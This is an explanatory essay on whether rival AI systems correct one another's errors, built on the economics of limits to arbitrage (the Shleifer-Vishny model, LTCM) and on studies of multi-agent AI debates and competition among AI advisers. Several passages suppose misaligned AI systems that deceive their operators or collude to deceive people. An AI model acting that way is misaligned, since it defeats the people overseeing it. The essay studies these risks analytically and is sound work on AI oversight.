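# When Competing AI Systems Fail to Correct One Another's Errors

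## Arbitrage and the correction of errors by rivals

A trader who spots a wrong price can make money by betting against it, and such bets push the price back towards what the asset is worth. Limits to arbitrage is a theory in financial economics about how costs, risks and constraints can hinder these bets, so that wrong prices last. Some researchers similarly expect a world with many competing AI systems to be safer than a world with one, because they think rivals will notice and counter one another's failures. There is no established theory of limits to arbitrage for AI, so the comparison between traders and AI systems is an analogy that still needs testing.

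Suppose the law gives people who leave a job sixty days to move their pension savings into a new account, and taxes the money if they miss the deadline. The most popular AI assistant tells everyone who asks that they have ninety days. Four rival companies run their own assistants, and any of them could notice the error. Users who follow the advice learn of the mistake months later, when the tax bill comes.

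Each of the four rivals is a potential checker, meaning an AI system, with the people who run it, that could detect and expose another system's error. Even if a checker has the right answer, someone still has to detect the error and have both a reason and the means to expose it, and the people relying on the error have to change course. In the pension case, savers would have to move their money before day sixty.

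### How a trade corrects a price

Arbitrage means buying underpriced assets and selling overpriced ones, which earns the trader a profit and moves prices toward fundamental value. An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the payments it will make, as distinct from its current price. *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* defines it precisely as the present value of those payments, discounted at the risk-free interest rate so that later payments count for less.

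*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes one of the simplest arbitrage trades in a real market. A futures contract is an agreement to deliver something on a later date at a price fixed now. Two such contracts are for DM250,000 in face value of German government bonds, deliverable on the same day. One trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. If the contracts were identical, which in reality they are not, a trader could buy in London and sell in Frankfurt. On delivery day, the trader would receive the bonds under the London contract, deliver them under the Frankfurt one, and keep the DM5,000 difference, whatever the price of the bonds that day.

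In textbooks this takes no capital and carries no risk. On real exchanges, anyone who opens a contract must pay a deposit, called margin, which is DM3,000 in London and DM3,500 in Frankfurt. The trader therefore pays out DM6,500 before receiving any of the DM5,000. If both prices soon meet at DM242,500, each exchange credits the trader with DM2,500 and returns the deposit.

But the gap may widen before it closes. Suppose the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 while the London price stays the same. The Frankfurt exchange now requires the trader to pay DM5,000, which it passes on to the other side of the contract. The trader has put in DM11,500 and is showing a loss, even though anyone who opened the same trade now would stand to make DM10,000, twice the original profit. A trader with enough cash can pay, wait, and still make the original DM5,000 in the end, but one without it has to close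 out at a loss by buying in Frankfurt and selling in London, which pushes the two prices further apart.

The real trade was riskier than this, because the two contracts differed in trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms. A trader could not count on a perfect match even at the end.

### Why economists expected prices to come right

The classic argument for trusting traders came from a dispute about exchange rates. In 1944, Ragnar Nurkse argued, mainly from the history of the French franc between 1922 and 1926, that floating currencies invite destabilising speculation. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that speculators can destabilise a price only if, on average, they sell when it is low and buy when it is high, which loses them money (Tavlas, 2024, *The Antagonists*).

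Fama (1965), in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*, made a related argument about shares. Fama accepted that mistakes can spread. A buyer who wrongly thinks a share is cheap may attract others who agree and persuade some who doubt it, pushing the price up into a bubble. But if the market also has enough sophisticated traders who are good at estimating what the company is worth, they will sell when the price rises above that value, and the bubble will burst early or never form.

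Investors on the losing side of these trades later acquired a name. A noise trader acts on a mistaken belief about an asset's value, treating noise as if it were information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, sum up the case that Friedman and Fama made against worrying about such people. Arbitrageurs trade against them and hold prices close to fundamental value, and in the process the noise traders lose money until they drop out of the market. On this view an error stays small while it lasts, and it also ruins whoever keeps making it. (De Long and colleagues went on to dispute both halves.)

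The argument depends on an assumption about arbitrageurs that Shleifer and Vishny think is false. Fama mentioned, almost in passing, that the traders must have "sufficient resources". Shleifer and Vishny say this assumes a very large number of tiny arbitrageurs, each betting so little against the wrong price that none runs short of cash or much minds the risk, while their bets together move the market. In their view, the millions of small traders mostly lack the knowledge to spot a wrong price. The few specialists who have it trade with money from outside investors, who understand little of what the specialists do and may withdraw their money after a loss.

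*Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) recounts a case from Lamont and Thaler that shows how badly this can go. On March 2, 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld computers, on the stock market. It promised to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share, even if the rest of 3Com's business was worth nothing. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so 3Com should have closed at $145 or more, but it closed at $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion, and the mispricing lasted about two months.

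Anyone with a newspaper and a pencil could have found that error, so finding it was not the obstacle. The obstacles that Gromb and Vayanos then survey all affect traders who already know that a price is wrong: the risk of the trade, the expense of selling borrowed shares, and limits on how much they can borrow and how much capital of their own they can raise.

### Four steps from error to correction

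The Palm case suggests that correcting an error has four requirements. Someone must detect the error, have a reason to act on it, have the means to act, and be heeded. If any one of these is missing, the error survives.

A variety of AI systems helps most with detecting errors. Systems that different companies train on different data, by different methods, may make different mistakes, so one can catch errors that another misses. Proposals for diverse AI ecosystems start from this kind of variety. For instance, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, want competing agents with differing aims to keep any single one from dominating. But it is unclear how much variety the market offers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list homogeneity and correlated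 failures among the dangers of interacting systems, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports forecasting errors so similar across models that asking three is barely better than asking one. In the pension case, two of the four rivals might have picked up "ninety days" from the same outdated web page.

A real difference between systems makes it possible to detect an error, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. When a rival assistant answers "sixty" to its own users, the error goes undetected unless someone compares the two answers. Such comparisons are not routine, and Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test their systems in isolation.

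Now suppose one of the four companies does notice the error. Its own customers already get the right answer. Exposing the error might lead some users to leave the market leader, but they will not all go to the company that exposed it. If they spread evenly, that company bears the whole cost of the exposure and gains a quarter of the departing customers. With nine rivals instead of four, it would gain a ninth, however differently the rivals build their systems. On this simple reckoning, adding more competitors, and more varied ones, raises the chance that somebody sees the error but lowers what any one of them earns by exposing it. This leaves out a good deal, including the publicity that goes to whoever speaks first and the market leader's likely interest in exposing the checker's errors in return.

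Rivals need different means to act on different kinds of error. For the pension deadline, a rival needs only an ordinary user account and enough repeated questions, in varied wording, to show that the model regularly gives the wrong answer. Testing whether a model would deceive the people running it under unusual conditions may require access that only the model's owner can give. When the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, both relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The exercise was useful, but it depended on consent, and a company that feared what a competitor might find could have declined.

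A rival that announces the mistake must also get people to act on the correction. Users have a fair reason to discount what it says, because it sells a competing product. The market leader has to accept the criticism and change its system, and the savers who got the wrong answer last month and have not asked since have to learn of the mistake before their sixty days run out. Variety helps a little, because four separately built assistants that agree on sixty days make a better case than one, but it does not help the correction reach those savers.

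*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for groups of varied AI agents over a single powerful one, but acknowledges that "just having diverse AI agents isn't enough" and that the agents must also work together well. This point concerns agents that share a task. Companies that compete for the same customers have less reason to cooperate than such agents do, so working together should be harder for them.

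### How far the comparison holds

The table sets the main terms of the market story beside their nearest counterparts among AI systems.

| In a market | Among AI systems | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | An error that people rely on | Loose: an error has no price |
| Fundamental value | The correct answer | Good where a machine can check the answer, loose elsewhere |
| Noise trader | A user, or another AI system, that accepts the error | Loose: the user's loss is not the checker's gain |
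| Arbitrageur | Checker | Fairly good: both need skill, resources and a motive |
| Capital | Compute, staff time, access and credibility | Loose: money buys only some of these |

The bond trader needed only capital, and more of it would have been enough at any point. A checker needs several resources that do not easily substitute for one another. A company with plenty of processors still cannot examine a model whose owner refuses access, and no budget will make the public trust a firm that raised two false alarms last year. Credibility does resemble the confidence that outside investors place in a fund manager, which is probably the closest match in that row.

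The comparison between fundamental value and the correct answer works well when something eventually settles what is correct. The bond contracts have a delivery date, and the pension advice leads to a tax bill. A computer can check a formal proof line by line and give the result at once. Many of the questions people ask AI systems can't be settled in this way, such as whether to take a job in another city or whether a government should raise its interest rate. An adviser can be wrong about those for years without anybody being able to prove it.

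The mismatch over price weakens the analogy most. As the economics site Econlib explains, the prospect of profit motivates people to trade undervalued and overvalued shares, and their trading moves the price toward value. The same trade therefore rewards the trader and corrects the error. Whoever sells the Frankfurt contract pushes its price down without having to publish a report or convince anyone else. If the trader can hold on until the prices meet, the exchange pays out the profit.

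Nobody can sell the ninety-day answer short. A checker that discovers the mistake can announce it, but earns nothing from the announcement itself, and nothing changes until other people act on it. Any reward has to come from customers who switch, a regulator who pays for inspections, or a bounty for each confirmed mistake. A bounty would partly restore the link between being right and being paid, if somebody funds it and somebody competent judges the claims.

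The lack of a price also means that no exchange can force a checker to abandon a correct answer. When the Frankfurt contract rose, the trader owed another DM5,000 that same day. A company whose assistant keeps answering "sixty" owes nothing when another hundred thousand people come to believe "ninety". It may still lose customers to the more popular product, and its owners may tire of paying for checks that bring in no revenue.

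## The case that a diverse set of AI systems corrects itself

No developer can yet guarantee that a powerful AI system is aligned, meaning that it will always pursue the goals its users want. Relying on a single system therefore risks relying on a misaligned one, while a group of several is more likely to include at least one that is aligned. People who could never control a very capable system on their own might still decide the outcome by siding with one such system against another. Systems with unrelated designs should also find it harder to deceive people together. The researcher Eric Drexler thinks variety makes such collusion difficult, but he has not persuaded everyone.

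Having more systems also makes it more likely that at least one is badly misaligned, so the case depends on how the well-aligned ones respond. Two research groups have tried to show that the systems would restrain one another.

### An argument from the limits of computation

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, start from the claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. They rely heavily on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program and every input. *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution* applies this result to an AI agent that runs a program in the background. The agent's answers settle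 down if the program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. A procedure that could tell which agents settle down could solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

This result is weaker than the paper's argument requires. It shows that no method works for every conceivable agent, but a particular agent may still be predictable, just as programmers can prove that some programs stop. The paper argues that a system simple enough to be fully predictable would be too limited for general intelligence. But a system could be unpredictable in some respects and provably safe in others.

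The proof is also in tension with the idea that rival systems will correct one another. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write in the longer version they released in 2025 that, by the same proof, "steering an AI behaviour is equally impossible". If so, rival systems can't steer a misaligned one either, yet in their conclusion they rely on people and friendly AI systems to do that. It makes more sense to read the proof as ruling out guaranteed control, while influence may often work anyway. That would apply to a developer training its own model as well as to a rival arguing with it.

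The proposal for competing agents with different aims, which its authors call agentic neurodivergence, does not depend on the proof. One agent might maximise overall welfare while others follow moral rules, seek the truth or look for novelty. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes the result as an ecosystem of systems "that can balance and correct one another".

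Part of the appeal is arithmetic. The authors argue that the chance of every agent turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, provided the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. If each of five agents had a one in ten chance of turning harmful, all five would do so together only once in 100,000 times. But suppose half of each agent's risk came from something that affected all five, such as the same flaw in their training data. The chance of joint failure would then be about one in twenty. (How often real models fail together is something researchers can measure.)

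Even then, one sound agent out of five is no use unless it can change what the others do. The experiment studied this kind of influence.

### Ten debates between language models

The researchers staged ten debates on ethical questions, such as whether to ban factory farming and whether countries should treat a basic income as a human right. In one setting, commercial models including ChatGPT, Grok and LLaMA argued with each other and with a human expert who tried to provoke them into extreme positions. In the other, openly available models argued among themselves, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to provoke the others. Some of the remaining models also had roles, such as putting human interests first or maximising efficiency.

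The agents spoke in turn, and the provocations came 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the way through each debate. A debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or once the agents began repeating themselves. The debates produced 1,029 comments, all from models that are now several generations old.

To detect changes of opinion, the researchers compared each comment with the ones before it. Their stability index weights meaning at 40 per cent, emotional tone at 30 per cent and the complexity of the text at 30 per cent. They counted a change of opinion when the index fell below a threshold, which differed by topic. They attributed the change to a provocateur if the provocateur had recently made a similar comment, or if its shifts in meaning tracked the agent's.

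The commercial models rarely changed position, while the open models did so often, usually under the influence of the provocateurs. The commercial models' comments fell into at most five clusters of meaning, compared with more than twelve for the open models. The human expert seldom changed any model's position. According to King's College London, the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already wrong.

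The first half of that claim has better support than the second. The human expert pushed the models towards extreme views, and the authors report no trial in which a commercial model started from a harmful position and others tried to bring it back. The idea that such a model would be harder to correct is an inference from how little the models' opinions changed. It may well be right, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the commercial models were more sensitive to human attempts to change their opinion, which is hard to reconcile with that inference.

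The debates also don't allow a like-for-like comparison, because the commercial models faced one human while the open models faced two other models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think the second provocateur probably explains some of the extra variety. The scores are also largely untested, as the researchers checked a sample of the debates themselves, without outside judges.

A more basic problem is that an agent can change its opinion without being corrected. Most of the debate questions have no agreed answer, and none of the scores depends on whether a comment is true. In the open setting, the two provocateurs were the most influential agents, and two other models, Qwen and dolphin-phi, often agreed with them. If TinyLlama had persuaded the whole group to accept its proposal for government by AI, the group would have counted as highly influenceable, the quality the authors associate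 with resilience.

A direct test would need questions with known answers, such as the pension deadline. In some debates, one agent would start with the correct answer of sixty days and several would start with ninety. In others, one would start with ninety and several with sixty. If agents switched to sixty much more readily than to ninety, that would be evidence of correction. If they switched equally readily in both directions, their openness to influence would spread errors as fast as it removed them.

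### Rival advisers whose biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) make a more exact case in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They consider a user, Alice, and several AI providers, none of which shares her goals exactly. A utility function describes each party's goals by giving a score between 0 and 1 to every combination of an action Alice might take and a state of the world.

Their central condition is about the whole market. Give each provider's utility function a weight of zero or more, so that the weights add up to one, and take the weighted average. The condition holds if some choice of weights reproduces Alice's utility function, give or take a constant, to within a small error ε for every action and every state:

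|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is Alice's utility function, the U's are the providers' utility functions, the w's are the weights, a is the action, y is the state and c is the constant. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull. Adding providers can enlarge this set but never shrink it, so the condition gets easier to meet in a more varied market. No single provider's utility function has to be close to Alice's.

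The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective combines patients' health with sales of its sponsor's drug. Suppose that for a certain kind of patient, drug A is worth 0.5 and drug B is worth 0.6. Maker A's model adds 0.1 to its own drug and takes 0.1 off its rival's, so it scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 and ranks the worse drug higher. Maker B's model has the opposite bias and scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.7. The two models' average scores are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, which are the true values, so ε is zero even though both models are biased.

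The doctor never has to work out this average. It matters because of how the providers behave when they compete, which the authors model as a game in five steps:

1. Each provider commits to a rule for how its model will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it.
2. Alice sees all the rules and decides how she will question the models and act on their answers.
3. Chance selects a case. Alice sees some facts about it and the models see others.
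4. Alice talks to each model separately for a set number of rounds.
5. She acts, and everyone receives the score that her action brings them.

In a Nash equilibrium of this game, no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. The paper's first theorem covers cases in which one perfectly aligned adviser could lead Alice to the best action that everybody's combined information allows. In those cases, she does at most 2ε worse in any equilibrium with the misaligned advisers than she would with the aligned one.

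Suppose the doctor in the example is prescribing drug A to patients who would do better on B. Each prescription is worth 0.6 to maker A and 0.4 to maker B. If either model revealed the truth, the doctor would switch to B, and the scores would become 0.5 and 0.7. Maker B would gain 0.3, so it has a reason to reveal the truth, and the original situation is not an equilibrium. The same holds for any numbers, as long as the average of the companies' scores equals the patient's. Anything that helps the patient then raises the companies' total, so at least one of them must gain.

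The general proof uses the same argument with weights. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule that an aligned adviser would use. The weighted sum of the providers' gains is roughly Alice's gain, so her gain cannot be much above zero either. The approximation may be off by up to ε before the switch and up to ε after it, so her gain is at most 2ε. The argument also works only if Alice acts the same way whichever provider tells her the truth.

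This is closer to arbitrage than anything in the pension case, because Maker B sells more of its drug by correcting the doctor.

### A bias that every adviser shares

Now suppose the patient would do best with no drug, which is worth 0.65. Suppose also that both models overvalue any prescription by 0.3, perhaps because both companies gain when doctors get into the habit of prescribing.

| Treatment | True value | Maker A's model | Maker B's model | Average |
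|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Drug B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| No drug | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

No choice of weights can fix this. Any weighted average of the two models puts drug A at 0.70 or more and drug B at 0.80 or more, so "no drug" always comes last, although it is the best option. The constant c doesn't help, because it shifts all three rows equally. (If both models also overvalued "no drug" by 0.3, c would absorb the bias, but such a bias would do no harm anyway.) The smallest possible ε is now 0.15, and the theorem allows patients to end up as much as 0.3 worse off than with an aligned adviser.

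The incentive to tell the truth is gone too. Both companies would rather see either drug prescribed than none, so neither gains by telling the doctor to wait. Adding a third drug maker with the same bias would not help. In general, if each provider's utility is Alice's utility plus a private bias and a shared bias, weighting the providers' utilities may cancel the private biases. But because the weights add up to one, the shared bias remains in full.

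The condition also concerns only what the providers want. In the model, they all see the same information and everyone starts from the same correct probabilities, so no provider can make a sincere mistake. Suppose instead that all five pension assistants gave the ninety-day deadline by mistake. Even if every provider wanted exactly what the savers want, making ε zero, the savers would still miss the real deadline.

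### Two more theorems

The first theorem requires an adviser who could lead Alice to exactly the right action. The second relaxes this requirement but assumes that Alice follows a fixed procedure. In every round she honestly reports how good she thinks each action is, and at the end she picks an action at random, favouring those that look better (economists call this quantal response). The theorem also assumes that her information and the models' are substitutes, meaning roughly that the more she learns from them, the less her own information adds. She then falls short of the best possible result by at most 2ε, plus a term for errors in her estimates and another for the randomness of her choice.

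Longer conversations shrink the error in her estimates, but extremely slowly by the paper's formulas. For a choice between two actions, it takes about sixty trillion rounds with one honest adviser to ensure that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth nine times out of ten. That is a worst-case figure. A real conversation might reach this accuracy in minutes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

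The third theorem uses a different game, in which Alice first tests every provider, as an employer might before signing a contract, and then uses only the one that serves her best. In equilibrium she again does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, to within 2ε, but this result needs no assumptions about how information is distributed. If the chosen provider served her badly enough, at least one provider would gain by offering the aligned rule, and she would then choose that provider.

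### How well the condition holds in tests

The paper suggests two ways in which a market might meet the condition. Commercial biases may offset each other, as with the drug makers. Or every developer may aim at what users want and make random errors that average out across developers. For this second case, the paper gives a formula for how many systems are enough. With ten actions, 100 states, an ε of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives 611 systems. Fewer might be enough in practice, but there are nowhere near 611 independent developers of leading models. The formula also assumes that each system's errors are independent of the others' and average out to zero, so it doesn't apply if the systems share a bias.

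To see whether real models come close, Collina and colleagues ran tests on two datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1 mini score 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense, and treated those scores as Alice's. They made 100 "providers" by rewording the prompt. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, Alice's scores were the average ratings of real viewers, and the providers were again 100 versions of a prompt. For both datasets, they fitted the weights on part of the data and checked them on the rest.

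With all 100 providers, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single provider's on ETHICS, and about 71 per cent lower on MovieLens. Starting with six quite different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS or fans of different genres for MovieLens, gave similar results.

Those are large improvements, but the ETHICS test can't reveal a bias that all the providers share. The same model produced both Alice's scores and the providers', so any bias in that model would appear in both and not count as an error. MovieLens is the better test because its ratings come from people, and there the simple average of the providers did worse than the best single provider. If the providers had erred independently around the truth, averaging 100 of them should have removed most of the error. The fitted weights did much better, but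 fitting them required the viewers' own ratings.

A third test compared real people's answers to American opinion surveys with those of nine language models. For most of the topics reported, a weighted combination of the models matched individual respondents better than any single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

All three tests measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error for any action in any state. A combination that is close on most films could still be badly wrong about a few. The authors point out that the proof of the third theorem needs the condition only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under an ideal adviser, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

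They also simulated the game in which Alice chooses one provider, using small games with at most six providers, about three to nine actions and a single message instead of a conversation. They let the providers take turns improving their offers until none could gain by another change, and they also searched for the equilibrium worst for Alice. Her score never fell below the theoretical limit, though it sometimes equaled it. In most of the games, adding a second provider already helped her considerably. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result for competition, since real markets have a handful of leading developers rather than hundreds.

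### What the theorems assume

The theorems make strong assumptions about Alice. She must know how each model will behave in any conversation, draw the right conclusions from its replies, and act on them in the best way, or else follow the script of the second theorem. Because she stands for every user, the theorems also assume that all users want the same thing. The paper leaves users with different aims to later work.

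The providers have to commit to their rules in advance. The authors think this suits current models, whose weights stay fixed after training, but will fit less well as AI agents keep more memory and change over time. In the game, a provider also loses nothing by revealing the truth, and every provider cares what Alice finally does, even if she never uses its product. A company whose drug she might prescribe does care about her final decision, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant probably cares more about whether she uses the assistant at all.

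Finally, the guarantees apply only in equilibrium, and the authors acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games of this type. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that broad claims about equilibria with several advisers are delicate, and instead studies a single misaligned adviser. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no provider can gain by changing course alone, so several providers might still gain by making a deal. The guarantees also depend on competition. Collina and colleagues show that Alice can miss the best outcome if the providers choose their rules without regard to one another, even when the condition on their goals holds.

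## How those who bet against an error lose their funding

In the game that Collina and colleagues analyse, an adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. But an arbitrageur can be right and still run out of money, as in the bond trade. Shleifer and Vishny built a small model of what happens when arbitrageurs trade with other people's money. The model is relevant to AI because many checkers also depend on people who cannot judge for themselves whether the checker is right.

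### A market with three dates

The model follows one asset, with fundamental value V, over three dates. On date 3 everyone learns V and the price moves to it, so anyone who buys for less than V and can wait until then is certain to profit. Shleifer and Vishny deliberately left out the risk of misjudging V, to see whether arbitrage could fail without it.

Noise traders are too pessimistic about the asset on dates 1 and 2. Arbitrageurs know its true value, V, from the start, so they buy it. Their money comes from outside investors, who know neither V nor how the arbitrageurs' strategy works.

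S₁ and S₂ stand for the noise traders' pessimism on dates 1 and 2, measured as the amount by which the price would fall short of V if nobody else bought. On date 1 the noise traders spend V − S₁ on the asset and the arbitrageurs spend D₁. There is exactly one unit of the asset, so its price p₁ equals what the two groups spend together:

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

If the asset is still too cheap on date 2, the arbitrageurs spend all the money they have by then, F₂, because a certain profit is only one date away. The price is then:

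p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

Shleifer and Vishny assume that the arbitrageurs always have less money than it would take to cancel the pessimism, so they can shrink the error but not remove it. How much they have on date 2 depends on how they did on date 1:

F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

Here F₁ is the money the arbitrageurs manage on date 1, and D₁ is the part they put into the asset. The bracket is the fraction of D₁ they lose when the price falls from p₁ to p₂. The number a measures how strongly investors react, and it is at least 1. If a is 1, the money under management falls by the amount the trade lost, and investors don't replace the loss. If a is 1.2, investors withdraw another 0.2 for every 1 the trade loses. When the price rises, the bracket is negative and new money comes in.

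Shleifer and Vishny call this performance-based arbitrage. Someone who understood the trade would fund it based on its expected future return. These investors have only past returns to go by, which look worst just after the asset's price has fallen.

### Selling as the bargain improves

In the paper's numerical example, V is 1, F₁ is 0.2, a is 1.2 and S₁ is 0.3. On date 2 the noise traders either correct their error or become more pessimistic, in which case S₂ is 0.4. If the chance that they become more pessimistic is below 35 per cent, the arbitrageurs do best by investing everything on date 1, so D₁ is 0.2, the same as F₁.

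With only the noise traders, the price on date 1 would be 0.7. The arbitrageurs invest 0.2, which raises the price to 0.9 and buys them 0.222 units.

Now suppose that the gloom deepens. The price and the arbitrageurs' money depend on each other, since a lower price means larger losses and larger losses leave less money to hold the price up. Putting the numbers into the equations gives:

p₂ = 0.6 + F₂

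F₂ = 0.2 − 0.24(1 − p₂/0.9)

Both conditions hold only when F₂ is 0.1636 and p₂ is 0.7636. The price has fallen by about 15 per cent, so the arbitrageurs lose 0.0303, and investors withdraw another 0.0061.

The same shock does less damage if investors behave differently:

| After the loss, investors … | Arbitrageurs' money on date 2 | Price on date 2 | Units they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace everything lost | 0.2000 | 0.8000 | 0.250 |
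| replace nothing, withdraw nothing (a = 1) | 0.1714 | 0.7714 | 0.222 |
| withdraw more (a = 1.2) | 0.1636 | 0.7636 | 0.214 |

A buyer who waits for the price to reach V can expect to make 11 per cent if they buy on date 1, and makes 31 per cent if they buy on date 2. Yet when a is 1.2, the arbitrageurs sell on date 2, cutting their holdings from 0.222 to 0.214 units.

Most of the damage in this example comes from losses that nobody replaces, which lower the price from 0.8 to 0.7714. The withdrawals lower it by less than another 0.01, but they turn arbitrageurs who would have held on into sellers, and the effect grows with a. If a were 3 and the arbitrageurs still invested everything on date 1, they would have no money left on date 2, and the price would drop to 0.6, the same as it would be without any arbitrageurs.

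The market also becomes more fragile. If S₂ rises by a further 0.1, the price falls by about 0.136, compared with 0.1 if funding were steady. The added pessimism lowers the price by 0.1 directly. Arbitrageurs then lose about 0.027 of their funding, which lowers the price by another 0.027, which makes them lose a little more funding, and so on.

Arbitrageurs who see this coming may hold back from the start. When the chance of more gloom is 50 per cent, they invest only 0.1743 on date 1 and keep the rest for date 2. The price on date 1 is 0.8743 instead of 0.9, so the error is larger before anyone has lost any money. If the gloom deepens, they have more to spend, and the price on date 2 falls only to 0.7766.

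### Why sensible investors take their money out

In the model, investors who withdraw from a fund just before it recovers are fully rational, even though they look foolish afterwards. They see a loss and have to guess whether the manager had bad luck, the noise traders became more confused, or the manager is no good. They should leave only in the last case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all managers are skilled. A skilled manager has a year this bad one time in ten, and an unskilled manager three times in ten. After such a year, the chance that the manager is skilled drops from a half to a quarter. An investor who moves the money elsewhere acts reasonably, even if this manager is in fact skilled and certain to profit later.

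How strongly investors react to a loss depends on how much managers differ in ability. If investors knew that all managers were equally able, they would learn nothing about skill from a loss. They might even infer that prices had moved further from value, which would be a reason to add money. For the same reason, Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to react more strongly to losses at a young fund than at one with a long record.

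A confident manager could try to keep investors by offering to bear part of any further loss. Shleifer and Vishny doubt this would work, because a manager who has just lost heavily may be unable to pay. An unskilled manager could also make the same offer and hope to get lucky, since nobody can make a bankrupt manager pay more.

### The model's limits

Some funds don't let investors withdraw their money whenever they like. Shleifer and Vishny mention that some hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy people, lock money in for one to three years. Closed-end funds never have to give it back. But Shleifer and Vishny think few funds have lock-ups because they also trap investors with bad managers. Closed-end funds held about $20 billion of American shares in 1993, against $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds. A lock-up also doesn't bind the fund's lenders, who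 can usually demand their money faster than investors can.

Traders with their own money could also raise the price by buying on date 2. If enough of them did, the other arbitrageurs would recover their losses and nobody would need to sell. Shleifer and Vishny accept this, but they expect such traders to be scarce after a very large shock. By then most people who understand the market have already invested their money in it, and outsiders lack the experience and reputation to step in.

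The paper does not show in general whether performance-based funding makes prices worse on average. It does in the version above, because the error either disappears or deepens between the first two dates. If prices recovered in stages, the early gains would bring the arbitrageurs new money and speed up the rest of the recovery. The paper's firm conclusion is about extreme cases, in which arbitrageurs have already invested everything and the error then grows. This is compatible with Friedman's argument about speculators, since the arbitrageurs in the model make money on average, although they lose it when prices are furthest from value.

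The paper describes a real case from 1990 and 1991, when the shares of American commercial banks fell sharply and investors who specialise in cheap shares bought heavily. The shares kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell, which pushed prices down further. Bank shares later did very well, but many of the funds did not last long enough to benefit.

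### Long-Term Capital Management

Eighteen months after Shleifer and Vishny published their model, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly went bankrupt while holding trades that its managers had good reason to expect would make money. John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at the bank Salomon Brothers, ran LTCM with partners including the Nobel laureates Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund returned 20 per cent in 1994, 43 per cent in 1995, 41 per cent in 1996 and 17 per cent in 1997 (Fleming and Liu, *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, 2013).

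LTCM looked for similar assets whose prices had drifted apart, bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short. MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage* (2006), describes a typical pair, Royal Dutch and Shell, which split the income of a single oil group 60 to 40. Their shares should therefore have traded in a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8 per cent too much relative to that ratio. LTCM bet that a change in British tax law would close most of the gap.

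Trading on such gaps earns very little per dollar, so the fund borrowed heavily. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions. It began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and in August held over $125 billion of assets, more than 25 times as much, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). A loss of just under 4 per cent on those assets would have used up all the capital.

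On 17 August 1998 Russia stopped paying some of its debts and devalued the ruble. Investors around the world rushed into assets that were safe and easy to sell. LTCM had mostly shorted such assets and bought riskier counterparts, so almost all of its trades lost money at once. It lost $1.8 billion in August, or 44 per cent of the capital it had at the start of the month. The Royal Dutch premium at times exceeded 17 per cent, although the two companies still shared their income in the same way.

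This was date 2 of the model. On 2 September Meriwether wrote to LTCM's investors that the opportunities were "among the best that LTCM has ever seen" and invited them to put in more money. The letter was on the internet within minutes. Instead of attracting capital, it spread fear that the fund was about to fail, which further lowered the prices of assets people believed it held.

The fund's own investors could not withdraw, because they had agreed to leave their money in for at least three years. But whenever prices moved against LTCM, it had to hand more collateral to the banks on the other side of its trades. By September there was so little trading that nobody could say exactly what many of the contracts were worth. The banks had reason to choose values that hurt LTCM, since they would keep the collateral if the fund went bankrupt. One of LTCM's partners told MacKenzie that such valuations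 cost the fund around $1 billion on its stock-index options alone.

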